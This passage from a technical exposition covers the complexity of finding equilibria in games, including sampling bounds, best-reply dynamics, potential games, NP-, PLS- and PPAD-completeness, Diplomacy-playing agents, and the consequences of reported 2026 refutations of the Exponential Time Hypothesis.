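| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,199 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2,442 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 2,120 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 29,958 |
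| 2 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2,995,733 |

With sixty players, 1,199 draws take about 71,000 random choices, while the exact sum has 2^59 terms. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of actions and the inverse of the allowed failure probability, but it quadruples when the error is halved.

The loss from a wrong choice can be almost twice the error in each average. If the best action's average is 0.05 too low and another action's is 0.05 too high, the player may pick an action almost 0.1 worse than the best. To get within 0.05 of the best, the player needs each average to be accurate to within e = 0.025, which takes 4,794 draws.

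Payoffs also have to be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the sixty-firm entry game they range from −115 to 3, so an error of 0.05 on the new scale is 5.9 points in the original game, more than a lone entrant earns. Reducing the error to one point takes about 41,700 draws, which is still trivial for a computer.

Sampling works poorly when two actions have nearly equal expected payoffs. In the coin-tossing game with the extra player, if exactly one of the 2^k assignments satisfies the formula, A beats B by only 2^−(k+1). Detecting a difference that small by sampling takes a number of draws proportional to 4^k, far more than the 2^(k+1) terms in the exact sum. A player who only wants a good payoff loses almost nothing by picking the wrong action, but anyone using the comparison to find out whether the formula has a solution would get the wrong answer.

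Sampling can give a badly wrong answer when a rare outcome has very large stakes. Suppose 20 rivals each toss a coin to decide whether to enter. A player who enters earns 1 unless all 20 rivals enter too, in which case the player loses 10 million. The chance of that is about one in a million, so the expected payoff of entering is about −8.5, and staying out for 0 is better. But a sample of 1,199 draws has a 99.9% chance of missing this outcome and showing an average of 1. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but an error of 5% of the payoff range is now half a million points. With this bound, guaranteeing an error within one point takes about 3 × 10^14 draws, while the exact sum has only about a million terms. A player who knows which outcome is dangerous can calculate its contribution separately, but one who relies on sampling alone would probably not discover that it exists.

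The draws must also reflect how the other players behave jointly, including any correlation between their choices. Suppose that action A yields 1 if two rivals choose differently and 0 otherwise, that action B always yields 0.4, and that each rival enters half the time. If the rivals choose independently, A averages 0.5 and is better than B. If they follow a shared signal and always choose alike, A yields nothing. A player who draws each rival's action separately would choose A in both cases, and in the second case more draws would only make the player more confident in the wrong choice. Drawing from records of the rivals' joint choices would solve the problem, provided that the rivals continue to behave as they did. The problem does not arise in the entry game, because each entrant lowers the payoff by the same amount, so the average payoff depends only on each rival's separate probability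 of entering.

A player who knows nothing about the others' behaviour has no distribution to sample from. The player can instead look for an action that does well whatever the others do.

### When the others can answer

Planning for every possible reply is also the natural approach when the others will see the player's move before choosing. The player asks whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a second move such that, for every second reply, and so on, the final payoff reaches some target. Logicians call statements of this form *quantified Boolean formulas*, which attach "there is" or "for every" to each variable of an ordinary formula. The order of the variables matters. "For every y there is an x equal to y" is true because x can copy y, but "there is an x equal to every y" is false because y can be chosen to differ from x, just as the second player in matching pennies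 can always win after seeing the first player's coin.

Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is PSPACE-complete. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program can evaluate the formula by following one branch of the tree at a time and reusing the memory for the next. With sixty variables, it needs to store only the formula, the sixty current choices and one partial result per level, even if it visits 2^60 leaves. Every problem in NP or PP is also in PSPACE, because a program can try the candidates one at a time, reusing the same memory, and keep a running count.

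Much of this difficulty comes from the length of the game. If the number of alternations is fixed, the problem is in the polynomial hierarchy, so by Toda's theorem a fast method for exact counting would solve it. In this sense, looking three moves ahead is no harder than computing an exact average over opponents who move at random. PSPACE-hardness requires games in which the number of turns grows with the size of the description.

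A player's *maxmin value* is the highest payoff they can guarantee against every possible reply. It can be a poor guide if the opponents have their own interests. When three firms announce their decisions in turn, the first firm's maxmin value is 0, but by backward induction it can enter and earn 1. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, explain that a maxmin player assumes that opponents try to minimise the player's payoff, while a player using a *Stackelberg* strategy assumes that opponents maximise their own. Programs that treat all opponents as one hostile coalition make the same pessimistic assumption as a maxmin player. In a two-player zero-sum game, the maxmin and Stackelberg assumptions are equivalent.

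### Hidden information and teams

Li and colleagues study two-sided zero-sum games in which a player or team must use a pure strategy. They distinguish players who see every move, players who miss some moves but have perfect recall, and teams whose members each have perfect recall but don't share what they know. For every combination, they determine how hard it is to decide whether the pure maxmin value reaches a given target. Their results cover games written out as trees, games described by short rules, and opponents limited to a known list of strategies.

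If both sides see every move and the tree is written out, backward induction finds the player's best strategy. Hidden information can make the problem NP-hard even when the tree is small. For example, a game can be built from a 3-SAT formula in which each clause has three different variables. The opponent secretly picks a clause, and chance picks one of its three terms at random. The player sees only which variable the term contains and must call it true or false, earning 1 if the call makes the term true and 0 otherwise. This tree has only six leaves per clause. A pure strategy fixes one call per variable, so it is a truth assignment. It guarantees an average of at least 1/3 exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, because every clause then has at least one true term.

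A player who tosses a coin for each call guarantees an average of 1/2 in this game without solving the formula. Randomising also makes the general problem easier, because the sequence form gives the best randomised guarantee in polynomial time for two-player zero-sum trees with perfect recall. Li and colleagues give several reasons for studying pure strategies anyway. For example, a pure strategy is easier to verify and explain, and a security service that rarely changes its routine is in effect playing one.

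For a team, the pure-strategy question is hard even without chance moves. Given a 3-SAT formula, the opponent picks a clause, one team member sees it and picks a term from it, and a second member, who sees only the term's variable, calls that variable true or false. The team wins if this makes the term true, so it can guarantee a win exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The two members act like a single player who picks the term and then forgets which clause it came from, so a tree without perfect recall can encode 3-SAT in the same way.

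A best reply is even harder to compute when the game has a short description. Peterson and colleagues introduced *dependency quantified Boolean formulas* in 2001 to represent games in which team members see different variables. Li and colleagues report that deciding whether such a formula is true is NEXP-complete. *NEXP*, the exponential-time counterpart of NP, contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. The time hierarchy theorem implies, without relying on a conjecture, that no NEXP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

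A similar result holds for just two players if they can randomise over exponentially many actions. Ianovski proved that deciding whether a player in a zero-sum Boolean game can guarantee more than a given average payoff is complete for *EXP*, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve this problem.

Randomising helps a team less than it helps a single player if the teammates must randomise independently. Suppose two teammates each choose heads or tails while an adversary guesses. The team earns 1 if the teammates match and the adversary guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the teammates share a secret coin toss, they can guarantee an average of 1/2. If each must randomise alone, they can guarantee only 1/4, because they fail to match half the time. In this case the order of commitment also matters, unlike in two-player zero-sum games.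 If the adversary fixed its probabilities first, the team could earn at least 1/2 by agreeing on the side the adversary was less likely to guess.

Anagnostides and colleagues report that it is NP-hard to find, even approximately, the best result a team can guarantee when its members randomise independently. In games with hidden moves, the problem is still hard in general when teammates share a random signal, but efficient algorithms exist if their information differs only slightly.

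### Sampled replies in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines random-looking opponents, simultaneous moves and future replies on a scale that makes exact calculation impossible. Seven players each command a European power, and every turn they all write orders for their armies and fleets at the same time. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, a 2020 paper on the version without negotiation, Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind put the number of legal joint orders in one turn at between 10^21 and 10^64.

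Their method, *sampled best response*, draws candidate orders for one player and joint orders for the other six from neural networks that predict plausible play. It plays each candidate against each sample of joint orders for one turn, scores the resulting positions with a network that estimates how the game will end, and chooses the candidate with the highest average score. Fifty candidates and twenty samples would take 1,000 evaluations. By repeatedly training networks on the improved choices, Anthony and colleagues produced agents that clearly outperformed the best earlier programs.

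Hoeffding's inequality covers only the error from averaging over the other six players' orders. It doesn't help if the best order is missing from the candidates, if the network's evaluation of the position is wrong, or if the opponents don't play as the model predicts. Later in 2020, Gray and colleagues at Facebook AI Research replaced the best reply to a fixed prediction with a search for an approximate equilibrium among a short list of plausible orders for each power. Their program, SearchBot, ranked 23rd among 1,128 human players on the website webDiplomacy.

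Predicting opponents remained a problem. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent entirely through self-play, and it learned a style of play incompatible with that of agents trained on human games. In 2022, a group that included Bakhtin used self-play to improve agents while keeping their predictions and choices close to human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, the group's two Diplodocus agents ranked first and third by Elo rating.

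Meta's Cicero, announced in the same year, played the full game, including negotiation, and used its messages with the other players to predict their orders. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

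## Searching for a pure profile in which everyone best-replies

When every player has two actions, the profiles of an n-player game are the corners of an n-dimensional hypercube. For three players this is an ordinary cube. An edge joins two profiles that differ in only one player's action, so corner 110 of the entry game has edges to 010, 100 and 111. The hypercube has n × 2^(n−1) edges, which is 12 for three players and about 3.5 × 10^19 for sixty.

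We can draw an arrow on each edge, pointing to the profile that the switching player prefers, and leave the edge plain if the player is indifferent. A pure equilibrium is a corner that no arrow leaves. In the entry game, for example, arrows run into 110 from all three neighbours.

Exhaustive search checks each corner in turn for an outgoing arrow. It can stop at the first corner without one, but if the game has no pure equilibrium, it has to visit them all. Changing the order doesn't avoid this if the algorithm can get payoffs only through *payoff queries*, each of which returns the payoffs at one profile. Suppose players 1 and 2 play matching pennies while everyone else earns 0 at every profile. This game has no pure equilibrium, but an algorithm that skips even one profile can't rule one out, because the skipped profile might give every player their highest possible payoff, which would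 make it an equilibrium. Proving that there is none therefore takes all 2^n queries, even if P equals NP. A faster method needs more information, such as the rule that determines the payoffs or a limit on how many players affect each payoff.

### Switching to best replies in turn

A natural shortcut is to start at any profile, let one player who would gain switch to a best reply, and repeat until no player would gain by switching. In the entry game, starting from 000, firm 1 enters, firm 2 enters, and firm 3 stays out because two rivals are already in the market. The process reaches an equilibrium after two switches and checks only a few of the eight profiles. From 111, it takes only one switch.

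If all the firms switch at the same time instead, they can cycle forever. From 000, each firm sees an empty market and enters, which leads to 111. Each then sees two rivals and leaves, which leads back to 000. If the firms start with one entrant, the other two both join, which also leads to 111. Simultaneous switching therefore reaches an equilibrium of this game only if it starts there. However, if each firm that wants to switch does so with probability 1/2, the firms reach an equilibrium from 000 after 2.4 rounds on average.

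Players who take turns best-replying can also keep switching forever. In matching pennies the loser always switches, so play cycles through all four profiles. That game has no pure equilibrium, but switching can also miss one that exists. Suppose the winner of matching pennies earns 1 and the loser 0, and give both players a third action, walking away. If both walk away, each earns 2. A player who walks away alone loses 1, and the other earns 0. Both walking away is an equilibrium. But the best reply to heads or tails is always heads or tails, so if both players start with one of those, neither ever walks away.

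### Potential games

Taking turns always works in a *potential game*. In such a game, a function of the profile called the *potential* changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player switches alone. The entry game has the potential 4k − k^2, where k is the number of entrants. It equals 0, 3, 4 and 3 for zero, one, two and three entrants. For example, the second entrant earns 1 by entering, and the potential rises from 3 to 4.

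Each profitable switch raises the potential, so play never returns to an earlier profile. There are finitely many profiles, so the switching must stop, and it can stop only at a pure equilibrium. Every potential game therefore has at least one. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that congestion games, in which travellers choose routes and each road slows down as more people use it, are potential games. The argument applies only when players switch one at a time. If all three firms in the entry game leave at once, the potential falls from 3 to 0.

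How long the switching takes depends on how small the increases in the potential can be. Suppose sixty people each choose one of two rooms, and each person earns one point for every person in the other room. The number of pairs in different rooms is a potential. It is a whole number between 0 and 1,770 that rises with every switch, so there can be at most 1,770 switches, although the game has more than 10^18 profiles. If the points differ widely between pairs, the potential can take far more values, and counting them no longer gives a useful bound.

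In some potential games, an unlucky order of turns can make the search visit every profile. In the three-player game below, all players earn the same payoff in each profile, and this shared payoff serves as the potential.

| Profile | Each player earns | Next player to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 3 |
| 001 | 1 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 3 |
| 010 | 3 | 1 |
| 110 | 4 | 3 |
| 111 | 5 | 2 |
| 101 | 6 | 3 |
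| 100 | 7 | none |

This sequence is a *Gray code*, a list of all binary strings in which neighbours differ in one digit. For any n, a small circuit can compute a profile's place in the list, so the game has a compact description. With sixty players, the unlucky order takes 2^60 − 1 switches to reach the equilibrium. In the three-player game, a single switch from 000 reaches the only equilibrium if player 1 moves first.

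A good order isn't always available. Ahunbay and colleagues trace the worst-case result to 1991 work by Schäffer and Yannakakis, which implies that best-reply switching can take exponentially many steps in potential games. That result applies only to best-reply switching, and another algorithm might find an equilibrium directly, as the argument about two entrants does for the entry game.

Stronger evidence that the search is hard applies to every algorithm. *PLS* (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that ask for a solution no neighbour improves on, where an algorithm can quickly produce a starting solution, score any solution, and either find a better neighbour or confirm that there is none. Such a solution always exists, so NP-completeness, which concerns yes-or-no questions, is the wrong measure of difficulty. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that finding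 a pure equilibrium of a potential game with a short description is PLS-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would solve every problem in PLS in polynomial time. Researchers have looked for one since the 1980s without success.

The problem stays PLS-complete in games with a simple structure. In a *network coordination game*, each link in a network is a two-player game in which both players earn the same amount, and a player's payoff is the sum of their earnings over all their links. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, report that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete in these games and in congestion games where players choose paths through a network. They prove that finding any equilibrium, pure or mixed, is complete for CLS, a class contained in PLS. Allowing mixed strategies may therefore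 make the task easier, but a polynomial-time algorithm would still be a major surprise.

### Random games

Most games have no potential. A simple model of a typical game draws every payoff independently from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. Each arrow on the hypercube is then equally likely to point in either direction, independently of the others. A corner is an equilibrium if all n of its arrows point towards it, which happens with probability 2^−n. There are 2^n corners, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly one for any number of players.

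Some games have several equilibria and others have none. With two players, 14 of the 16 ways to draw the arrows leave at least one equilibrium.

| Players | Probability of at least one pure equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 76.5% |
| 4 | 70.4% |
| very many | 63.2% |

The last figure is 1 − 1/e. It follows because the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with an average of one.

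Switching is no better than going through the list in these games. When a player switches, one arrow at the new corner points in the right direction, but the other n − 1 arrows are unknown. The chance that the corner is an equilibrium is therefore 2^−(n−1), so a search that keeps finding new corners typically visits around 2^(n−1) of them.

When players take turns in a fixed order, the search usually fails long before then. Once it returns to an earlier profile with the same player to move, it repeats the same loop forever. The first repeat comes after roughly 2^(n/2) profiles, by the same reasoning as in the birthday problem. With thirty players that is about 33,000 profiles, while finding an equilibrium would take about 540 million. Choosing the next player at random helps the search escape from loops, because a different player may switch when it returns to the same profile, but it doesn't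 make new profiles any more likely to be equilibria.

Pure equilibria are far more common when players share interests. If all players earn the same random payoff at each profile, a profile is an equilibrium when its payoff is higher than those of its n neighbours, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). A game with twenty players then has almost 50,000 pure equilibria on average. Players reach one within a few switches, though often not a very good one. Random games with independent payoffs are therefore a poor guide to markets or traffic, where payoffs follow a common rule.

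### Proving NP-completeness

For circuit games, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. A proposed profile is quick to check, so the problem is in NP. To show it is also NP-hard, we can turn any circuit with k inputs and one output into a game with k + 2 players that has a pure equilibrium exactly when some input makes the circuit output 1. Deciding whether a circuit has such an input is a standard NP-complete problem.

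The first k players each set one input of the circuit to 0 or 1 and always earn 0. The two extra players each show heads or tails. If the circuit outputs 0, they play matching pennies. If it outputs 1, each of them earns 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

If the circuit outputs 0 at a profile, one of the extra players is losing at matching pennies and would gain by switching, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If the circuit outputs 1, the input players have nothing to gain by switching, and neither do the extra players if both show heads. The game therefore has exactly one pure equilibrium for each input that makes the circuit output 1. For the circuit "x and not y", the only equilibrium among the 16 profiles is x = 1, y = 0, heads, heads. Because this correspondence is one-to-one, counting the pure equilibria of a game is #P-complete.

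Computing the payoffs takes only a few more gates than the original circuit, so the translation is fast. The extra players can be any two players whose interests conflict whenever a condition fails. The input players don't need conflicting interests, and in this game they have no stake in the outcome.

In this construction, the extra players' payoffs may depend on everybody. A variation avoids that by starting from a 3-SAT formula and assigning one player to each variable and a separate pair of players to each clause. Each pair plays matching pennies unless its clause is true. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, and no payoff depends on more than five players. Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved in 2005 that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete even if each player has at most three actions and at most three other players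 affect their payoff.

### Asking players only to avoid their worst action

Ahunbay and colleagues weakened the best-reply requirement as far as they could and asked how hard it is to find a profile in which nobody plays a *worst response*. An action is a player's worst response if every other action would be strictly better, given what the other players are doing. With two actions per player, such a profile is the same as a pure equilibrium. With more actions the requirement is much weaker, since a player with ten actions, for example, need only avoid one.

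They proved that deciding whether such a profile exists is NP-complete, and counting such profiles is #P-complete, for any fixed number of actions that is two or more. Their proof extends matching pennies to more actions. With three actions, each input of a circuit gets a group of three players, numbered 1 to 3, who each choose 0, 1 or 2. Each player adds their own number to the sum of the group's choices, divides by three and earns the remainder. If the group chooses 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 2, so players 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 1 and 2.

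Under this rule alone, exactly one player in each group earns 0 and would earn 1 or 2 with either of the other actions, so someone in each group is always playing a worst response. The game also gives everyone a bonus of 4 if the members of each group all choose the same value, 0 or 1, and these values make the circuit output 1. Anyone who switches away from such a profile loses the bonus and can earn at most 2, so the profile is a full pure equilibrium. Every game built this way has either a pure equilibrium or no profile that meets even the weaker standard.

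Potential games always have a profile without worst responses, because they always have a pure equilibrium. Finding such a profile is PLS-complete, even when all players share the same payoff. The proof starts with a game in which each player has two actions and replaces each player with a large group, which has 144 members if each member has three actions. The members' choices together determine the original player's action. Ahunbay and colleagues showed that the rule for this can be chosen so that, whatever the group is doing, some member could reverse the original player's action by switching to any other choice. If the original player would gain from the reversal, every alternative is better for that member, so the member is playing a worst response.

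The results change if only some of the players have to do well. Suppose that at least a fraction α of the players must choose an action among the best fraction β of their own actions. Ahunbay and colleagues found a sharp threshold:

- If α ≤ β, a randomised algorithm finds a suitable profile in polynomial time with probability at least 1/2, and repeating it makes failure unlikely.
- If α > β, finding one is NP-hard.

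Random sampling is enough for the easy case. In a random profile, each player has at least a probability β of choosing one of their better actions, so on average at least a fraction β of players do. The algorithm draws n + 1 random profiles and checks each one. With two actions per player, it can find a profile in which half of the players best-reply. Finding one in which 51% best-reply is as hard as finding one in which everyone does, because the hard games have either a profile in which everyone best-replies or none in which more than half do. With 100 actions per player, it is easy to find a profile in which 99% of players avoid their worst action, but NP-hard to find one in which 2% best-reply.

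Some graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours in a network, are an exception. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours and every player has at least e(Δ^2 + 1) actions, where e ≈ 2.718, a profile without worst responses always exists. In a random profile, a player with m actions plays a worst response with probability at most 1/m, and this event is independent of the same events for all but at most Δ^2 other players. The Lovász local lemma, a result about rare events that are mostly independent of one another, then implies that a random profile has a positive chance of containing no worst responses. A randomised algorithm can find such a profile in polynomial time.

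Finding a pure equilibrium in the same games is NP-complete once players have 28 or more actions. The threshold is 28 because the condition on neighbours allows a player three neighbours only if there are at least e(3^2 + 1) actions, which is about 27.2. With 27 or fewer, each player has at most two neighbours, so the network consists of paths and loops, and an algorithm can solve the game by working along them.

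The exception is narrower than it looks, because the weaker standard is easy to meet in the proof's hard games partly as a result of how they are built. They reach 28 actions by copying the actions of a game that has at most three. Two copies of an action always tie, so neither can be strictly the worst, and the weaker standard rules out almost nothing.

Ahunbay and colleagues conclude that economists can't expect players to avoid even their worst responses through reasoning, agreement or learning, since somebody would have to solve an intractable problem. They acknowledge that this holds for the hardest games in the class, and they leave the average case open. In the entry game, each firm has only two actions, so avoiding the worst response means playing the best one, and firms taking turns all do so after two switches. The results also require the number of actions to stay fixed while the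 number of players grows. When each player has more actions than there are players, a profile without worst responses always exists.

### Can an algorithm beat 2^n?

NP-completeness suggests that no algorithm finds pure equilibria in polynomial time, but it leaves open many running times between polynomial and 2^n. Until October 2026, the Exponential Time Hypothesis seemed to rule out most of these. If the hypothesis had been true, finding a pure equilibrium would have taken time exponential in the number of players, even in games where each payoff depends on at most five players.

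On 16 October, an internal Claude model at Anthropic found a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. It had no human input and wrote about 14 million tokens (fragments of words) in the process. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on 26 October. Both companies produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

#### Games where few players affect each payoff

The consequences for games are most direct when each payoff depends on at most d players, including the player who receives it, for some fixed d. A true-or-false variable can represent each player's choice between two actions. For each combination of actions by the other players who affect a player's payoff, at most one of that player's two actions is not a best reply, and a clause with d terms can rule out exactly that case. Each player therefore needs at most 2^(d−1) clauses.

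In the three-firm entry game, firm 1 fails to best-reply at 000, 010, 001 and 111. The clause "firm 1, firm 2 or firm 3 enters" rules out 000, and the clause "at least one firm stays out" rules out 111. Two more clauses rule out 010 and 001. Adding the clauses for the other two firms leaves only 110, 101 and 011, the three equilibria.

The complete formula has n variables and at most n × 2^(d−1) clauses, and its satisfying assignments are exactly the pure equilibria, so deciding whether one exists is a d-SAT question. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) restate a version of OpenAI's theorem for formulas whose number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n. It gives an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments in time 2^(O(n/√(log n))), up to a polynomial factor. The algorithm can therefore count the pure equilibria of these games in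 less than exponential time. It can also find one by fixing the players' actions one at a time and checking each time that the count is still above zero.

Players with more than two actions need several variables each, but this only multiplies n by a constant if the number of actions is fixed. The result therefore covers the games with three actions and three neighbours that Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello proved NP-complete. Finding their pure equilibria takes less than exponential time, though probably more than polynomial time.

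#### How the new algorithm counts

Dias and Lima illustrate the method in the main part of OpenAI's paper with two clauses, "x1 or x2" and "x2 or x3". Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. Because both clauses contain x2, an algorithm can't count the solutions of each separately and multiply the counts, as it could if they shared no variable.

The method breaks the link gradually by replacing x2 in the second clause with a blend, (1 − T) × x2 + T × x3, where T can vary. It also writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the two polynomials and summing over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2T, which is the true count when T = 0. When T = 1, the second clause contains only x3, so the problem splits into a part with three solutions and a part with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The algorithm can work back from this value and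 the slope of −2 to the answer at T = 0.

For a large formula, the algorithm needs several values of T and also computes rates of change at each one. It can't cut every link at once, so it passes some information between the parts as short summaries, such as how many variables in a part are true. Smaller parts take less time to count but need more summaries. OpenAI's construction balances the two so that each part contains a shrinking fraction of the variables as n grows. An appendix to the paper gives another way to reach the better bound, which combines small tables along a network.

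#### The size at which the saving starts

None of this speeds up the search in a game small enough to write down. The version of Szeider's algorithm in the appendix tries every assignment when the input has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main part of the paper does the same for every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

Dias and Lima asked instead when the proved running time falls below 2^n. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, it does so only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. Their figure is larger than Szeider's because an algorithm can stop searching exhaustively on formulas much smaller than those for which its running time is proved to be below 2^n.

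A better constant would be of limited help. A running time of 2^(3n/√(ln n)), for example, would drop below 2^n only at about 8,100 players, where both would be far too large to be practical.

Older algorithms are more useful. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that solves 3-SAT in about 1.618^n steps, multiplied by the length of the formula. It applies to games in which each payoff depends on a player's own action and those of two others. For sixty players, 1.618^60 is about 3.5 × 10^12, which is about 330,000 times smaller than 2^60. At a billion steps a second, this reduces the exponential factor's share of the running time from 36 years to about an hour. Although this algorithm takes exponential time, it is faster than the subexponential one for any game that fits in a computer.

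#### What may still be impossible

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older, weaker one. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990, is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because √(log n) grows more slowly than any power of n.

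The construction with a pair of players for each clause turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a game with n + 2m players and a description of proportional length. If this hypothesis is true, a general rule that Brunner and colleagues prove for such translations implies that no algorithm finds pure equilibria of N-player games of this kind in 2^(N^0.99) steps. The new algorithms would then be close to the best possible, because further improvements could remove only factors smaller than any power of N from the exponent.

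The new bound does not directly give a faster search for games with large payoff circuits, because translating a circuit into a 3-SAT formula adds one variable per gate. The bound beats 2^n only if the number of gates stays below roughly n√(log n). If every payoff depends on every player and has its own circuit, each circuit needs at least n − 1 gates, for a total of about n^2. With sixty firms, that is at least 3,540 gates, so a search over 60 variables would become a search over thousands.

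The same obstacle appears outside game theory. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers network problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural formula for connectedness uses about n log n variables, which is already too many for the new bounds to give subexponential time.

A cleverer translation might avoid some of the extra variables, but a fast algorithm for all circuit games would also quickly decide whether a given circuit can output 1. The matching-pennies construction turns a circuit with k inputs into a game with k + 2 players. An algorithm that found pure equilibria in 1.9^n steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the circuits, would therefore decide this in about 1.9^k steps, including for formulas with clauses of unlimited length. Brunner and colleagues note that the conjecture ruling out such an algorithm for these formulas is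 still open after the refutations. If the conjecture is true, trying all 2^n profiles is close to the best general method for circuit games.

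## Searching for an equilibrium in mixed strategies

By Nash's theorem, every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. This settles whether an equilibrium exists, which was the hard question for pure strategies, so the remaining problem is to find one.

In the three-firm entry game, suppose that every firm enters with the same probability p. Entering then earns 3 − 4p on average, and staying out earns 0. A firm is willing to randomise only if the two earn the same, so p = 3/4. At this equilibrium, the probability that exactly two firms enter, as in the pure equilibria, is only 27/64, or about 42%. The probability that all three enter is also 27/64. Each firm earns 0 on average.

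The game has three more mixed equilibria. In each, one firm always enters and the other two enter with probability 1/2. Together with the symmetric equilibrium and the three pure ones, that makes seven. We can find them all by guessing which firms always enter, which always stay out and which randomise, then solving for the probabilities that make the randomising firms indifferent. There are 3^3 = 27 possible guesses for three firms and about 4 × 10^28 for sixty, compared with about 10^18 pure profiles for sixty firms.

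With three or more players, the equations for an equilibrium usually contain products of probabilities, and some games with whole-number payoffs have only equilibria with irrational probabilities, which fractions cannot represent exactly. Researchers therefore mostly look for an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than some error ε by changing strategy alone, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

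An approximate equilibrium is easy to find if a large error is allowed. In a game with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1, a player who tosses a coin earns on average the mean of the two actions' payoffs, which is at most 1/2 below the better one. If everyone tosses a coin, the result is an approximate equilibrium with error 1/2, and finding it requires no knowledge of the payoffs. Hardness results for these games therefore concern errors smaller than 1/2.

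### Following a path to its other end

*PPAD* ("polynomial parity argument, directed version") is the class of search problems that captures the difficulty of finding a mixed equilibrium. Christos Papadimitriou defined it in the 1990s using a graph with one vertex for every string of n bits. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form separate paths and loops. Two small circuits compute the next and the previous vertex. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it is one end of a path, and that path must have another end. The task is to find that other end or an end of any other path.

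Checking a proposed end takes one or two runs of each circuit. Finding one by walking along the path can take almost 2^n steps, and no known method is always much faster. PPAD contains every search problem that can be translated in polynomial time into this problem of finding an end.

The "parity" in the name refers to ends coming in pairs. One end is given, so the number of others is odd. Almost all games likewise have an odd number of equilibria. The entry game, for example, has seven.

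Fixed points connect equilibria to paths. For any game, we can define a continuous map that moves each player's strategy slightly towards better replies and leaves only equilibria unchanged. For symmetric play in the entry game, the map p → p + (3 − 4p)/10 raises p when it is below 3/4 and lowers it when it is above. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a region such as a line segment, triangle or cube to itself leaves some point fixed.

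If only one probability is unknown, the direction in which the map moves the midpoint of the segment shows which half contains a fixed point, and twenty such tests locate it to within one millionth. In two dimensions, the direction in which the map moves one point no longer shows which half to search. Roughgarden notes that finding an approximate fixed point is already PPAD-complete in two dimensions if the required precision is exponentially fine.

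His lectures explain how a walk finds a fixed point of a continuous map from a triangle to itself. Each point has three coordinates that are at least 0 and add up to 1, like the probabilities of three actions. The method cuts the triangle into small triangles and colours each of their corners red, green or blue according to a coordinate that the map lowers there. If a small triangle has all three colours, the map lowers each coordinate at one of its corners, so it can hardly move the points inside.

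To find such a triangle, treat each small triangle as a room and each edge with one red and one green end as a door. A room with all three colours has exactly one door, and every other room has two or none. On the outer boundary, a coordinate that is already 0 cannot fall, so doors occur on only one side, and their number is odd because the colour changes from red to green along that side. Someone who enters from outside and always leaves by the other door never visits a room twice, so the walk ends either in a three-coloured room or back outside. Each walk that comes back out uses two outer doors, so at least one walk must end in a three-coloured room. But if each side of the big triangle is cut into 2^n pieces, there are 4^n rooms.

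### What PPAD-completeness shows

This argument puts the search for an approximate equilibrium in PPAD. Papadimitriou conjectured that the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning every path problem can be translated into a game. More than a decade later, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved this for four players, and Chen and Deng soon proved it for two. The proofs construct games whose equilibria simulate the path's circuits gate by gate. A polynomial-time algorithm for two-player equilibria could therefore be used to find the end of every such path in polynomial time.

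PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. Megiddo and Papadimitriou explained why finding an equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose a translation turned every 3-SAT formula into a two-player game, and any equilibrium of that game revealed either a satisfying assignment or the fact that there is none. Every formula with no satisfying assignment would then have a short, quickly checkable proof that none exists, namely the equilibrium. Most complexity theorists doubt that such proofs always exist.

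If P equals NP, every PPAD problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, because its solutions are easy to check. The main reasons to believe that PPAD is hard are that nobody has found such an algorithm, that strong cryptographic assumptions imply there is none, and that algorithms limited to querying one vertex at a time provably need exponentially many queries.

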